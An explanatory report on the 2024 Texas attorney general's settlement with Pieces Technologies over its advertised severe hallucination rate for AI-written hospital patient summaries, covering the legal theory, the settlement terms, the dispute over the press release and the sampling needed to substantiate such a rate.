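# The 2024 Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies over the accuracy of its clinical AI

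## Pieces Technologies and the error rates it advertised, 2023 to mid-2024

Pieces Technologies is a Dallas-area health technology company that was independent until its sale in 2025. Its software uses generative AI, which composes text, to write short summaries of hospital patients' records. On 18 September 2024 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, announced a settlement with the company over its advertising. In its press release on the settlement, the Texas Attorney General's office (2024) accused Pieces of making false and misleading statements about its products. The company denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The dispute was over Pieces' advertised claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of its summaries contained a severe error. The company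 told the HIPAA Journal that this rate "was the sole focus" of the agreement. Hospitals can't easily count errors that rare, so a buyer judging whether such a product is safe relies heavily on the seller's figure.

### The company and its working summary

Pieces grew out of research at Parkland Health and Hospital System, a public safety-net hospital in Dallas. Ruben Amarasingham, a physician there with training in biomedical informatics, had noticed that some patients came back one to three weeks after discharge. He and his colleagues built mathematical models to predict who would return so that staff could intervene beforehand, according to a company profile by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. In 2012 the group left the hospital's structure and became a nonprofit, the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation, which received $45 million in research grants over the following years,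 according to MedCity News' *Founder of PCCI talks about path to Pieces Tech launch* (2016).

Dallas Innovates' *Children's Health, Investing Partners Back Pieces Technologies With $25M* dates the company's founding to 2015. Pieces Technologies announced its official launch in March 2016, with $21.6 million from investors and Amarasingham as chief executive. The investors included the Parkland centre and Children's Health, the large pediatric hospital system in Dallas. Parkland and Children's Health later used the company's AI summaries.

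In its early years, Pieces mostly sold software that predicted things such as discharge dates and the risk that a patient would be readmitted. The product at issue in 2024 was the working summary, a short AI-written account of a patient's condition that Pieces placed in the electronic health record. It went live at Houston Methodist in January 2023.

According to D Magazine, a Dallas monthly, the software condenses everything the hospital holds on a patient, which can run to 6,000 pages, into a summary of about 150 words. It draws on doctors' notes, laboratory results and readings from bedside machines, and updates the summary every two minutes as new information arrives. At Children's Health the summary was shorter, about 100 words. Amarasingham called it the "Here's the deal" statement, meaning what one doctor would tell another in the corridor.

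A second AI system then examines the drafts and flags the doubtful ones, which a team of board-certified physicians at Pieces corrects. By the magazine's account, a draft that was not flagged would reach the hospital without a company physician having read it. Finally, the attending physician, the doctor in charge of the patient, can read and edit the text before it enters the progress note or passes to a colleague. The magazine's wording leaves open how often doctors did so. A chief medical officer at Houston Methodist spoke of a "low percentage of edits" by clinicians but did not give the percentage. Few edits might mean that the summaries were good or that doctors were not reading them closely.

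Pieces called its programme for detecting, grading and correcting errors SafeRead. The company's 2023 announcements mentioned SafeRead mainly as the programme behind a guarantee to customers, and listed its technical components as contextual modelling, "collaborative and adversarial AI", human-in-the-loop supervision and automated clinical prompt engineering. Adversarial AI here means the second system, which looks for mistakes in the first one's output. Human-in-the-loop supervision means the physician reviewers, and prompt engineering means wording the instructions given to a language model.

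### Why an error in a summary matters

SafeRead was meant to catch hallucinations, which are incorrect or misleading outputs of a generative AI system. In a clinical summary, a hallucination is typically a statement that the patient's record does not support, and it usually reads as smoothly as the true statements around it. Wael Salloum gave MDedge, a news service for physicians, the example of an AI-written medical history that states "no known drug allergies" for a patient who has drug allergies.

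A wrong line of that kind can do harm well after someone first reads it. Pieces built the working summary partly for handoffs, when one doctor or nurse passes a patient to another, who at that point knows little about the patient. AWS cited an estimate from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, that 80% of serious medical errors involve miscommunication between caregivers during such transfers. The estimate supported the case for the product, since a clear summary should reduce miscommunication, but it also suggests how much harm a wrong summary could do. A nurse who starts a shift with a 150-word summary in place of 6,000 pages will not usually look for the page that contradicts it.

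A second route is through the progress note, the daily entry in which a doctor records how the patient is doing. The summary could become part of that note, and the software draws on doctors' notes, among other material, to write its next summary. An error that the attending physician missed could therefore return as source material under a doctor's name, and a later check against the record would find support for the false statement.

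A missing allergy could do more harm than a wrong date for a routine test, so a company reporting on safety has reason to grade errors by their potential harm. Pieces did this and advertised its severe hallucination rate, which was how often its summaries contained an error that the company's own scale classed as severe.

### The advertised rates

Pieces Technologies (2023) first advertised an error rate on 9 August 2023, in a release announcing that its system had written more than 1 million summaries for more than 72,000 hospital patients within seven months of going live. The release contained three different statements about errors. In the bullet points at the top, the company claimed "a very low hallucination rate of <.001", with no percent sign and without the word "severe". In the body, it claimed an "industry leading" severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%. Amarasingham also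 said that Pieces was on track for less than 1 severe error in 1 million summaries.

The first two figures agree if ".001" is a fraction, since one thousandth is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. But the bullet point covers hallucinations in general, while the body covers only severe ones. *D Magazine* dropped this distinction when it reported on the same milestone, writing that according to Pieces "just 0.1 percent of these summaries have errors". That is a much stronger claim than the one in the body of the release, because a product with very few severe errors may still have many small ones.

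Pieces Technologies changed the figure it advertised on 14 November 2023. *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023), its announcement about building its products on Amazon's AI services, claimed an "industry-leading observed severe hallucination rate of less than 0.001%". The local news outlet Dallas Innovates repeated the figure in *Irving's Pieces Technologies Launches 'Sculpted AI' for Health Systems*, giving the rate as "under 0.001%".

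The August bullet point gave the same digits without a percent sign. With the sign, the publicly claimed rate went from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, 100 times stricter, in a little over three months.

| Date | Wording | As a ratio | Severe errors per million summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2023, bullet point | "<.001" (all hallucinations) | under 1 in 1,000 | not stated separately |
| 9 August 2023, body | "less than 0.1%" | under 1 in 1,000 | under 1,000 |
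| 9 August 2023, forecast | "less than 1 error in 1 million" | under 1 in 1,000,000 | under 1 |
| 14 November 2023 | "less than 0.001%" | under 1 in 100,000 | under 10 |

The August and November claims are consistent, because both are ceilings and any rate below 0.001% is also below 0.1%. But the difference would matter to a hospital. A million summaries for 72,000 patients is about 14 per patient. At that ratio, the August ceiling of 0.1% would allow almost 1,000 severe errors in a million summaries, or one for every 72 patients. The November ceiling of 0.001% would allow one for every 7,200 patients.

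The November release did not mention the August figure or explain the change. It also introduced the word "observed," which presented the rate as something Pieces had measured, whereas the August figure was a forecast. This raises the question of what Pieces had examined and how.

### What the releases disclosed, and what they left out

The company published how many summaries the system had written and for how many patients, and reported that it worked in settings as different as organ transplantation, intensive care, and labour and delivery. The company also outlined the kinds of checks the system contained.

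Neither release defined a hallucination or explained what made one severe, so readers could learn very little about the rate itself. Those definitions alone can change a rate enormously. MDedge reported on a study by Mendel, another clinical AI firm, in which two widely used language models summarised patients' records and almost every summary contained at least one type of hallucination. Those were general-purpose models without Pieces' layers of checking, so the result doesn't measure the accuracy of Pieces' product. But it suggests how widely accurately reported rates could differ depending on whether they count every unsupported statement or only the most severe ones.

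Two million summaries existed by November, but Pieces also did not disclose how many of them anyone had checked for errors, how it had chosen those, or whether the reviewers had worked from the full record. If the physicians saw only what the second AI flagged, any severe error it missed would not be counted. Nor did the company say whether it had measured errors in the first draft, after its own physicians' corrections, or after the treating doctor's edits. Each would give a different rate, and a buyer might reasonably want the second, since that is the text hospital staff receive.

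It is unclear what Pieces counted as one summary, so the meaning of an error rate "per summary" is also unclear. A summary that refreshes every two minutes would go through 720 versions in a day, far more than the average of 14 per patient. Either Pieces counted only some of the versions as summaries, or the text changed far less often than *D Magazine* reported. The releases do not indicate which.

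In the November announcement, Pieces offered "Sculpted AI", which it would tailor to a hospital, a specialty or a single physician, and it planned to use several language models through Amazon's service. It published one error rate for all of this. It did not state whether the errors it had "observed" came from the system before or after the move to Amazon's new services, or whether the rate was the same across settings such as psychiatric wards and transplant units.

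In August Pieces offered a comparison, saying that some studies had found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patients' medical records. It is fair to compare summaries with human records, because a summary should not have to meet a standard that no human record meets. But an error rate per record is not directly comparable to an error rate per summary, since a whole medical record may hold thousands of pages and a working summary holds 150 words. Pieces also did not name the studies or say how they defined a serious error.

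People other than regulators would also think to ask for this information. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to evaluate AI summaries of medical text. Its first component was a taxonomy of errors, and it included a separate method for judging how much harm each error could cause. The paper appeared a year and a half after the November claim, so Pieces could not have followed it. Pieces published its own system for classifying errors only in October 2024, after the settlement, according to Carewe and Gold's episode notes for *NerdMDs*, a podcast by two physicians. The state and the company disagreed about whether the evidence behind the rate was adequate.

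### The guarantee, the customers and the money

In August 2023 Pieces stated that it "contractually guarantees" its low hallucination rate through SafeRead, and in November that it guaranteed "very low rates of severe hallucinations audited through" the programme. A contractual guarantee is a stronger signal than an advertising claim because the seller ordinarily loses something if the guarantee fails. How strong depends on the terms, and Pieces did not publish the threshold for the guarantee or what a hospital would receive if the company missed it. The audit also ran through SafeRead, which was Pieces' own programme.

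The guarantee still became a selling point. Carewe (2024) interviewed Amarasingham in March 2024 for *Ep 18* of the same podcast and listed the "hallucination guarantee" first among the things that set Pieces apart from its competitors, ahead of the second AI and the human reviewers. By then the company had become less specific about its error rate in some announcements. Pieces Technologies' *Pieces AI solution integrated within Children's Health pediatric inpatient clinical operations* (2023), dated 13 December, promised only "an extremely low rate of serious error".

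In the November release, Pieces named four large Texas health systems as customers: Houston Methodist, Children's Health, Texas Health Resources and Parkland. Two of them had other links to the company. The technology began at Parkland, and Children's Health had been an investor since 2016. The four systems' use of the product is therefore weaker evidence for the advertised error rate than its use by four unconnected buyers would have been, although Parkland and Children's Health may still have judged the product correctly and may have known it better than an outsider could.

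On 10 September 2024 Pieces Technologies (2024) announced that it had completed a $25 million financing round of new equity and converted notes. Children's Health invested again, as did OSF HealthCare, a hospital system that had also invested in 2016. The system had by then written more than 5.4 million summaries. At the maximum error rate advertised in August 2023, those summaries could include up to 5,400 severe errors, and at the November maximum no more than 54. In the announcement, the company called SafeRead a "patent-pending" platform to "minimize errors" but gave no error rate. Paxton announced the settlement eight days later.

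## The settlement of August and September 2024: legal theory and terms

On 4 June 2024, a few months before he announced the Pieces settlement, Paxton launched a data privacy and security initiative with its own enforcement team, as The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. The Katy News' *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Data Privacy and Security Initiative* carried his full statement, which included a warning to companies that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly". The team is part of the office's Consumer Protection Division and enforces several privacy laws, along with the much broader Texas Deceptive Trade Practices-Consumer Protection Act (DTPA), which dates from 1973 and forbids false, misleading or deceptive acts in trade. The DTPA has no special rules for AI, so the state had to treat Pieces' stated error rate like any other product claim.

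In *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy*, George and Newman (2025), partners at the law firm Haynes Boone, put the team at more than ten lawyers. They reported that the office's leaders had recently touted a "litigation first" strategy, preferring public lawsuits to private requests for information. The state and Pieces, however, reached an agreement without a trial.

Pieces signed that agreement on 5 August 2024, two months after the team's launch, so the investigation may well have begun before the team existed. The agreement reached the Dallas County district court on 21 August as cause DC-24-13476, and Paxton announced it on 18 September. The court approved it in an Agreed Final Order of 2 October 2024, which George and Newman cite as coming from the 191st Judicial District. The agreement's five-year term began with that approval and runs to October 2029.

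The agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance (the Assurance), a written promise to the state that settles a matter without an admission of wrongdoing. In it, the state alleged only that Pieces' claims "may have violated" the DTPA, as the law firm Kelley Drye noted in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, and the state gave no error rate of its own. George and Newman wrote that "no specific allegations were made". No court tested the state's case, so its strength depends on how well the advertised claim of under 1 severe error per 100,000 fits the statute.

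### The deceptive-practices theory

The DTPA is part of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*. Section 17.46(a) bans false, misleading or deceptive acts in any trade or commerce. Section 17.46(b) lists 34 specific practices, from turning back an odometer to promoting a pyramid scheme. The state may sue under either, according to the treatise *State Consumer Protection Law*, while private plaintiffs must rely on a listed practice or another specified ground, such as breach of warranty.

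Two items on the list apply to an advertised error rate. Item 5 covers claims that goods or services have characteristics, uses or benefits they lack, and item 7 covers claims that they are of a particular standard, quality or grade when they are of another. A severe hallucination rate describes a characteristic of the software and also measures its quality, so the claim would fall under both items if the true rate was above 1 in 100,000.

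A seller can often defend vague praise as "puffing", a boast that buyers don't take as fact, but that defence is much weaker for a number. In a Texas court case about an engine, the seller argued that most of its statements were puffing, but treated its claim about the engine's torque capacity as something a buyer could sue over. "Highly accurate", a phrase that Paxton's office also attributed to Pieces, is closer to puffing than "<1 per 100,000".

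A misleading claim is enough, so the state would not have needed to show that the number was false. According to the treatise, the usual test is whether an act could deceive "an ignorant, unthinking, or credulous person", which is a low bar for claims read by hospital executives. Even a correctly calculated rate could mislead if readers took "severe" to include errors that the company graded as less serious. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised two rates, one for "critical" hallucinations, which it put below 0.001%, and one for "severe" hallucinations, which it put below 1 in 100,000. The two figures are equal, and a reader could not tell from the labels whether they described one category of error or two.

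Proving the number false would have required checking a sample of summaries against patients' records, though perhaps not a very large one. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would have only about a 1% chance of containing a severe error. Finding one would be strong evidence against the claim, as long as both sides agreed on what counted as severe.

### Whether the state must prove intent

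Under items 5 and 7, an honest mistake is no defence. In the leading case, *Pennington v. Singleton* (1980), the seller of a used boat told the buyer that it was in "excellent condition" and "just like new", without knowing that an earlier repair had left the motor's gear housing inadequate. The Texas Supreme Court held the seller liable under both items. Justice McGee, writing for the court, noted that only four items on the list at the time expressly required knowledge or intent, and reasoned that the legislature would not have written the requirement into those four if it applied to all of them.

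McGee added that a buyer should be able to presume that a seller knows the facts behind his claims about his goods. By that reasoning, Pieces could have broken the law if its rate was wrong, even if it sincerely believed the rate was right.

It is less certain whether the general ban in section 17.46(a) requires knowledge or intent. In a 1982 case the Supreme Court of Texas noted that *Pennington* had not discussed the question, and it distinguished misrepresentations from failures to disclose. Item 24 on the current list, which covers failure to disclose, applies only if the seller knew the information and withheld it to induce a sale. The state could probably have shown that Pieces knew its own definition of "severe", but it would have been harder to show that the company left the definition out of its advertising to win customers who would otherwise have declined.

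Under section 17.47, the state can ask a court for an injunction and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Whoever sets the penalty must consider whether the defendant knew that the conduct was illegal. The section does not define how to count violations. If a court counted one for each of the four hospitals that the state mentioned, the maximum would be $40,000, a small sum for a company that had just raised $25 million. The maximum could be much higher if the court counted every publication of the claim.

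### Hospitals as buyers

Pieces sold to hospitals, and the DTPA is a consumer protection law. The statute counts businesses as consumers unless they have assets of $25 million or more. Large private hospital systems almost certainly exceed that limit and so could not have sued Pieces as consumers under the DTPA. Parkland might have been able to, because the statute also counts subdivisions and agencies of the state as consumers, regardless of their assets.

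These limits matter much less to the attorney general. Section 17.47 allows the state to sue "any person" who engages in an unlawful practice if the state believes a suit is in the public interest. The state does not have to show that a consumer bought anything or relied on the claim, as a private plaintiff must when suing over a listed practice under section 17.50. The definition of trade and commerce includes advertising and covers trade that affects the people of Texas "directly or indirectly". A patient whose doctor relies on a faulty summary fits that description quite well.

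Pieces could still have argued that section 17.49 exempted its sales from the statute. The section exempts any "cause of action arising from a transaction" worth more than $500,000 to the seller, with an exception for a consumer's home, and a hospital contract could easily exceed that amount. The state could have answered that its case arose from the advertising and not from any one contract. *Texas AG uses consumer protection law*, by health privacy lawyers at the law firm Hogan Lovells, treated the settlement as a sign that the office was increasingly willing to use the statute in sales between businesses. That fairly describes the office's policy, but an agreed settlement does not establish that a court would have accepted the theory.

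A federal court soon read the statute more narrowly in *Texas v. Pfizer* (2024), the state's DTPA suit over statements about how well Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine worked. The U.S. District Court dismissed the suit in a two-page order on 30 December, partly because the statements had no connection to "trade or commerce" or to a "consumer transaction". If the state always needs a consumer transaction, a case about hospital software becomes harder to bring.

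The facts of the Pfizer case were very different. Bexis (2025) explained on the Drug and Device Law blog that the federal government had bought the vaccine and given it away. Pfizer itself argued that the DTPA covers "private business transactions" and not large government health programmes. Pieces sold to private hospitals, so that argument would have helped Texas against Pieces. The judge also relied on federal immunity and preemption, which had nothing to do with the meaning of the DTPA. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Texas v. Pfizer Inc* (2025) lists the state's appeal as pending.

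### Substantiation

Section 17.46(c) connects the Texas statute to federal advertising law. When the state sues under section 17.47, courts interpreting the general ban are to be guided "to the extent possible" by the list in section 17.46(b) and by how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and federal courts have interpreted section 5(a)(1) of the FTC Act. Courts need not follow every FTC decision, and *State Consumer Protection Law* notes that breaking an FTC rule is not in itself a violation of the DTPA.

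The guidance matters because of substantiation, the requirement that an advertiser have adequate evidence for a claim when making it. The FTC treats a factual claim in an advertisement as implying that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. An advertiser without one has deceived its audience, even if later tests prove the claim true. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the cost of testing the claim and the harm it could do if false. If the advertisement implies a particular kind of evidence, the advertiser must have that evidence.

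Pieces had called its rate "observed", which implies measurement. To claim with 95% confidence that its rate was below 1 in 100,000, a company would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors, because a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would produce that result about 5% of the time. If it found any, it would need to check more. At five minutes per summary, which is quick for records that can run to thousands of pages, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 12 years for one full-time reviewer. Pieces could have used other evidence, such as corrections and complaints from hospitals, but it would then have had to show that these reliably revealed severe errors.

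Substantiation was probably the state's strongest theory, because the state would not have had to establish the true rate. It could have asked to see the evidence and argued that it was too weak to support so precise a claim. Sections 17.60 and 17.61 of the DTPA allow the division to require sworn statements and demand documents before it files a suit. This might explain how the state could object to the number without offering its own, but the lack of specific allegations makes that impossible to confirm.

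### What Pieces promised

The Assurance left all these questions undecided. Under section 17.58 it is not an admission of a past violation, but if the company later breaks its terms, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove the state's case unless the company rebuts it. After the settlement, the state would mainly need to show that Pieces had published an error rate without the required explanation, rather than persuade a court that doing so was misleading.

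Paragraph 17 applies whenever Pieces advertises a metric for the output of its generative AI. The company must disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, these disclosures must be easy to notice and understand, so a definition hidden in a technical appendix would not satisfy the requirement. Pieces may instead have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. A hospital would then have an outside check on the number, though it might learn less about what the number meant. Pieces can also avoid the duty by advertising without metrics.

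An advertisement that repeated the old rate under the disclosure option might read as follows. Every detail after the rate itself is invented for illustration:

> Our severe hallucination rate is under 1 per 100,000 summaries. We call a hallucination severe if the patient's record does not support the statement and acting on it could cause death or lasting injury. Our physicians compared 400,000 summaries with the full records and found no severe hallucinations. We chose the summaries at random from those delivered to 12 hospitals between January and June. We counted each patient's summary once a day, after our own corrections and before any edits by hospital staff.

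Most of this was missing from the company's 2023 releases. With this information, a hospital could see that the rate excluded errors causing only temporary harm, and that Pieces had counted errors after making its own corrections. But paragraph 17 does not set a standard definition of "severe" or a minimum sample size, so Pieces could disclose that it had checked only 500 summaries and still comply.

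Paragraph 18 forbids false, misleading or "unsubstantiated" claims about any feature, testing or use of the company's products, including claims about their accuracy and the data behind them. Claiming an error rate of under 1 in 100,000 based on 500 summaries would comply with paragraph 17 but very likely break paragraph 18. False and misleading claims were already illegal, but before Pieces agreed to this term, the state had to rely on section 17.46(c) and federal practice to argue that unsubstantiated claims were too.

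Under paragraph 19, the company must give every current and future customer documents describing the type of data and models used to train its products, each product's intended use and known limitations, and how staff might misuse it. The documents must also warn of the physical or financial harm that a wrong summary could cause to patients or the people treating them, and include what a hospital needs to train its users. Pieces had advertised that its software summarises, charts and drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", although a physician's review was one of the product's safeguards. Hospitals should now learn from the documents what their staff still have to check. Patients and researchers may never see the documents, because they go to customers.

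The remaining terms concern enforcement:

| Paragraph | Subject | How it fits with the DTPA |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Monitoring of the company's compliance | The state also keeps its powers to demand documents and sworn statements |
| 22 | Release of the state's claims | Section 17.58(d) allows matters closed by an Assurance to be "reopened at any time" |
| 24 | No private right of action under the Assurance | Anyone who already had a right to sue under the DTPA keeps it |
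| 31 | Modification or rescission | If the parties agree to rescind the Assurance, later breaches are no longer prima facie evidence |

The release in paragraph 22 suggests that the state has finished with the 2023 claims, but section 17.58(d) appears to let the state return to them. If it tried, a court would have to decide which provision prevailed.

Pieces emphasised how limited its commitment was, telling the HIPAA Journal that a five-year limit was "not the norm" for such agreements and that the attorney general could rescind this one, on request, as early as a year after it took effect. The earliest date for that would have been October 2025.

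The Assurance contains no penalty. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) contrasted this with the $10,000 per violation that the DTPA allows. The state obtained no money, but it secured disclosure duties that the statute does not impose on AI companies in general, without having to prove any of the disputed points in court. Pieces avoided a lawsuit and a finding against it.

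### The "first-of-its-kind" claim

In the headline of its September release, the Texas Attorney General's office announced a settlement in a "First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation". In the text, it also applied "first-of-its-kind" to the settlement itself, which it described as being with an AI healthcare technology company. In both places, the office limited the claim to health care and did not say that Texas was the first government to act against misleading statements about AI.

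Lawyers differed on how to describe what was new about the settlement. Hogan Lovells called it "first-for-Texas", while Troutman Pepper (2024), another law firm, considered it the first by any attorney general under a state consumer protection act to involve generative AI. Troutman Pepper's claim is broader than the headline's in covering every industry, but it leaves out federal agencies. By July 2025 the Texas Attorney General's office had dropped the reference to health care and was calling the agreement a "first-of-its-kind generative AI settlement". The 2024 headline is the easiest of these to defend. The product and the kind of number in dispute were new, but Texas could have used the same legal theory against the seller of any machine with an advertised failure rate.

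## The dispute over the announcement and the number

Pieces objected to much of the text beneath the press release's headline, though it did not dispute the words "first-of-its-kind". In a statement published the next day in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company called the release a "disappointing and damaging misrepresentation" of the Assurance. It told Fierce Healthcare that the release was "wholly inconsistent with" what it had signed. The dispute was over whether the release described the agreement fairly and whether the advertised rate was right. Anyone can compare the release with the agreement, but the public had no way to check the rate.

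### The press release and the filing

Pieces signed the Assurance and so had a say in its wording, but the attorney general's office wrote the press release alone. The press release goes further than the Assurance on almost every point.

| Subject | Press release | The Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised rate | "likely inaccurate" | The claims "may have violated" the DTPA |
| Safety | The metrics may have deceived hospitals about it | Absent from the allegations, but paragraph 19 requires warnings about harm to patients |
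| Public interest | The company's claims put it at risk | Absent from the allegations |
| Future accuracy claims | Pieces will accurately disclose how accurate its products are | Paragraph 17 applies only if Pieces advertises a metric |
| Hospital staff | Pieces will ensure that they understand how far to rely on the products | Paragraph 19 requires documents for customers, including what they need to train users |

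The Texas Attorney General's office also varied the strength of its claims within the release. It first referred to allegations that Pieces had made "false and misleading statements", then said the investigation had "found that Pieces made deceptive claims", and finally said the metrics were "likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals". The last version is the closest to the Assurance, but it still includes a judgement about the number, which the filed allegations do not.

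The attorney general's office called the rate likely inaccurate but published no reason to think that the true rate was higher, such as errors it had found or a broader definition of "severe" than the company's. Weak evidence for the rate would have justified calling it unsubstantiated, but not likely inaccurate.

Some coverage was harsher still. Texas Scorecard reported that the investigation had found the number "inaccurate", omitting the word "likely". *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, by the journalist Fox, described allegations that the tools "had put patient safety at risk". *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG*, in the legal newsletter State AG Report, attributed the charge of deceiving hospitals about safety to the Assurance itself. Hospital executives were more likely to read a news story than a court filing, so Pieces had a practical reason to contest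 the release.

### The company's reply

Pieces "strongly" believes that it stated its error rate accurately, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The company had graded errors on its own scale, which it said took several years to build, and no industry-wide scale existed for AI summaries of hospital stays. Without a common standard, the state would have struggled to show that Pieces had graded errors wrongly rather than just differently. The allegations concerned only how the company reported a rate based on that scale, and it paid nothing. If the state had proof that the rate was wrong, one might expect the filing to include it, or at least to impose a penalty.

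The lack of detail in the Assurance is consistent with either a strong or a weak case against Pieces. Parties who settle often leave out what they cannot agree on, and a company that denies wrongdoing will rarely sign a document that sets out the evidence against it.

Pieces Technologies told Legal Newsline that the Assurance "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products". That is true of the allegations, but it is hard to reconcile with paragraph 19, which requires the company to warn of physical harm to patients. Safety is also difficult to separate from the number, since a risk scale presumably ranks errors by the harm they could do to a patient. The company itself connected the two in August 2023, when it wrote that its hallucination guarantee underscored its "focus on safety".

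Much the same applies to the statement that the rate was the "sole focus" of the agreement. The allegations focused on the rate, but the promises in paragraphs 18 and 19 cover much more.

Pieces had a stronger argument about the public interest, since the state named no patient whom a summary had harmed. The phrase "public interest" may echo the DTPA's condition that a suit be in the public interest, but meeting that condition falls far short of showing that the public was at risk.

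The lack of an industry standard for "severe" partly supports the company's position, but it also gave the company more reason to define the term. Pieces was correct that this was "not a financial settlement", though the state had never claimed to have collected any money. Pieces also stressed that the agreement could end early, but only the state can decide whether it does.

### What the number counts

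Anyone testing the rate would first need to know which errors Pieces called severe. Errors can be hard to classify. In the primary care study *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and identified 11 errors in the AI-written ones. They labelled only one a hallucination, although all 11 would probably qualify under the definition Pieces used, "incorrect or misleading" output.

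The summary reported a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". According to the record, the doctor had increased the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Another doctor reading the summary might conclude that the disease was progressing and prescribe more, while a more cautious one would order the test and discover the mistake. Reviewers could therefore reasonably grade the error as severe or minor.

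Clinicians disagree about which omissions from a medical summary are important. *CARE* (2026) proposes an automated safety check for AI-written medical summaries. In its test on short consultation notes, two clinicians judged which omissions were important. The system's omission error was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

Because the rate Pieces claimed is so low, small disagreements over grading can change the result greatly. Suppose that 1 summary in 100 contains a hallucination, which would be a good result. Then 100,000 summaries contain 1,000 hallucinations, and fewer than 1 of those can be severe if the company's claim is true. A reviewer who agreed with Pieces about every fact in the patients' records, but moved ten of the 1,000 into the severe class, would get a rate ten times higher than the advertised ceiling.

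Another company's number would not help a hospital interpret Pieces's, because two vendors could each publish a "severe" rate and mean different errors by it. In *Toward Hallucination-Free AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, Abridge, which sells software that writes notes from recorded medical visits, grades how well the source supports a statement separately from how severe an unsupported statement is.

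The "<1 per 100,000" that the state quoted also has no unit, so it could refer to summaries or sentences. For the 5.4 million summaries that Pieces had produced by September 2024, a rate of 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries would allow 54 errors. A 150-word summary might contain ten sentences, in which case the same rate per sentence would allow 540. The company's August 2023 forecast was for errors per "summaries generated", which suggests that it counted by the summary.

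Finally, the rate depends on when someone counts the errors. Suppose first drafts contain 1 severe error per 1,000 summaries, SafeRead removes nine in ten of them, and attending physicians remove nine in ten of the rest. The rate is then 1 in 1,000 for the drafts, 1 in 10,000 when the summaries reach the hospital and 1 in 100,000 after the physicians' edits. A company could truthfully publish any of these figures. TORTUS, the clinical AI company behind the framework of Asgari and colleagues, took a stricter approach to grading harm by assuming that no clinician would review or correct the note.

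### How many summaries someone would have to read

Once the terms are defined, reviewers can test the claim by reading *n* summaries chosen at random. Let *p* be the true share of summaries that contain a severe error. The chance that the reviewers find no severe error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate reasonably consistent with a sample with no severe errors. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

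That is why the reviewers would need 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to support a claim of under 1 in 100,000. If they found one severe error, they would need about 474,000 summaries, and if they found two, about 630,000.

The formula assumes that reviewers notice every severe error in the sample. If they catch only half, the true rate is twice the observed rate, and the sample must also double.

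| Summaries read, no severe error found | Upper bound per 100,000 if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound per 100,000 if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 600,000 | 0.5 | 1 |

Physicians could not realistically do this much reading. In the 2024 study by Mendel and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 230 people. Those summaries were 500 words long. If the time fell in proportion to length, 150-word summaries would still take about 138,000 hours. The experts also missed some hallucinations that Mendel's own detection software found, although the software tended to overcount.

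A company therefore has to leave most of the checking to software, as Pieces did with SafeRead, so the measured error rate depends on how many errors the software misses. The check in *CARE* flagged 73 (88%) of the 83 hallucinated sentences that clinicians had identified in 46 documents. If it caught the same share of severe errors, the true rate of severe errors would be only about 14% higher than the observed rate.

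There are reasons to doubt it would hold. The sample was small, and the method became less reliable when the researchers used it on a new kind or length of document without recalibrating it, which matters because hospitals used Pieces' product on very different kinds of ward. The method also did worst when errors in the calibration labels tended to match the AI judge's own errors. That is a concern for any system in which one language model checks another, because both may miss the same errors.

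Pieces could have measured SafeRead's miss rate by planting false statements in summaries and counting how many it caught, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Its physicians could also have read a random sample of the summaries that SafeRead had passed. But if they had read 10,000 and found no severe errors, the rate among the passed summaries could still have been as high as 30 per 100,000, which is 30 times the advertised ceiling.

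Texas might not have needed a sample to show that the claim was false. The claim implied at most about 54 severe errors in all the summaries written by September 2024, so 100 confirmed cases in hospital complaints or the company's own logs would have refuted it, provided that both sides accepted the grading. The state has not said whether it found any such cases.

### Measured rates in other systems

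Published studies report far higher error rates, although they measured different things. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes from simulated consultations. The clinicians judged 1.47% of the sentences, or about 190, to be hallucinated. They classed 44% of those as major, meaning that the errors could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about 84 major hallucinations, or 0.65% of sentences and about 19 for every 100 notes.

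Pieces claimed fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 summaries, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The other figure came from notes based on transcripts of conversations, not hospital records, and no company physician corrected them before the count. The scale for rating their errors also had only two classes, so "major" probably covered many errors that a finer scale would rate below "severe".

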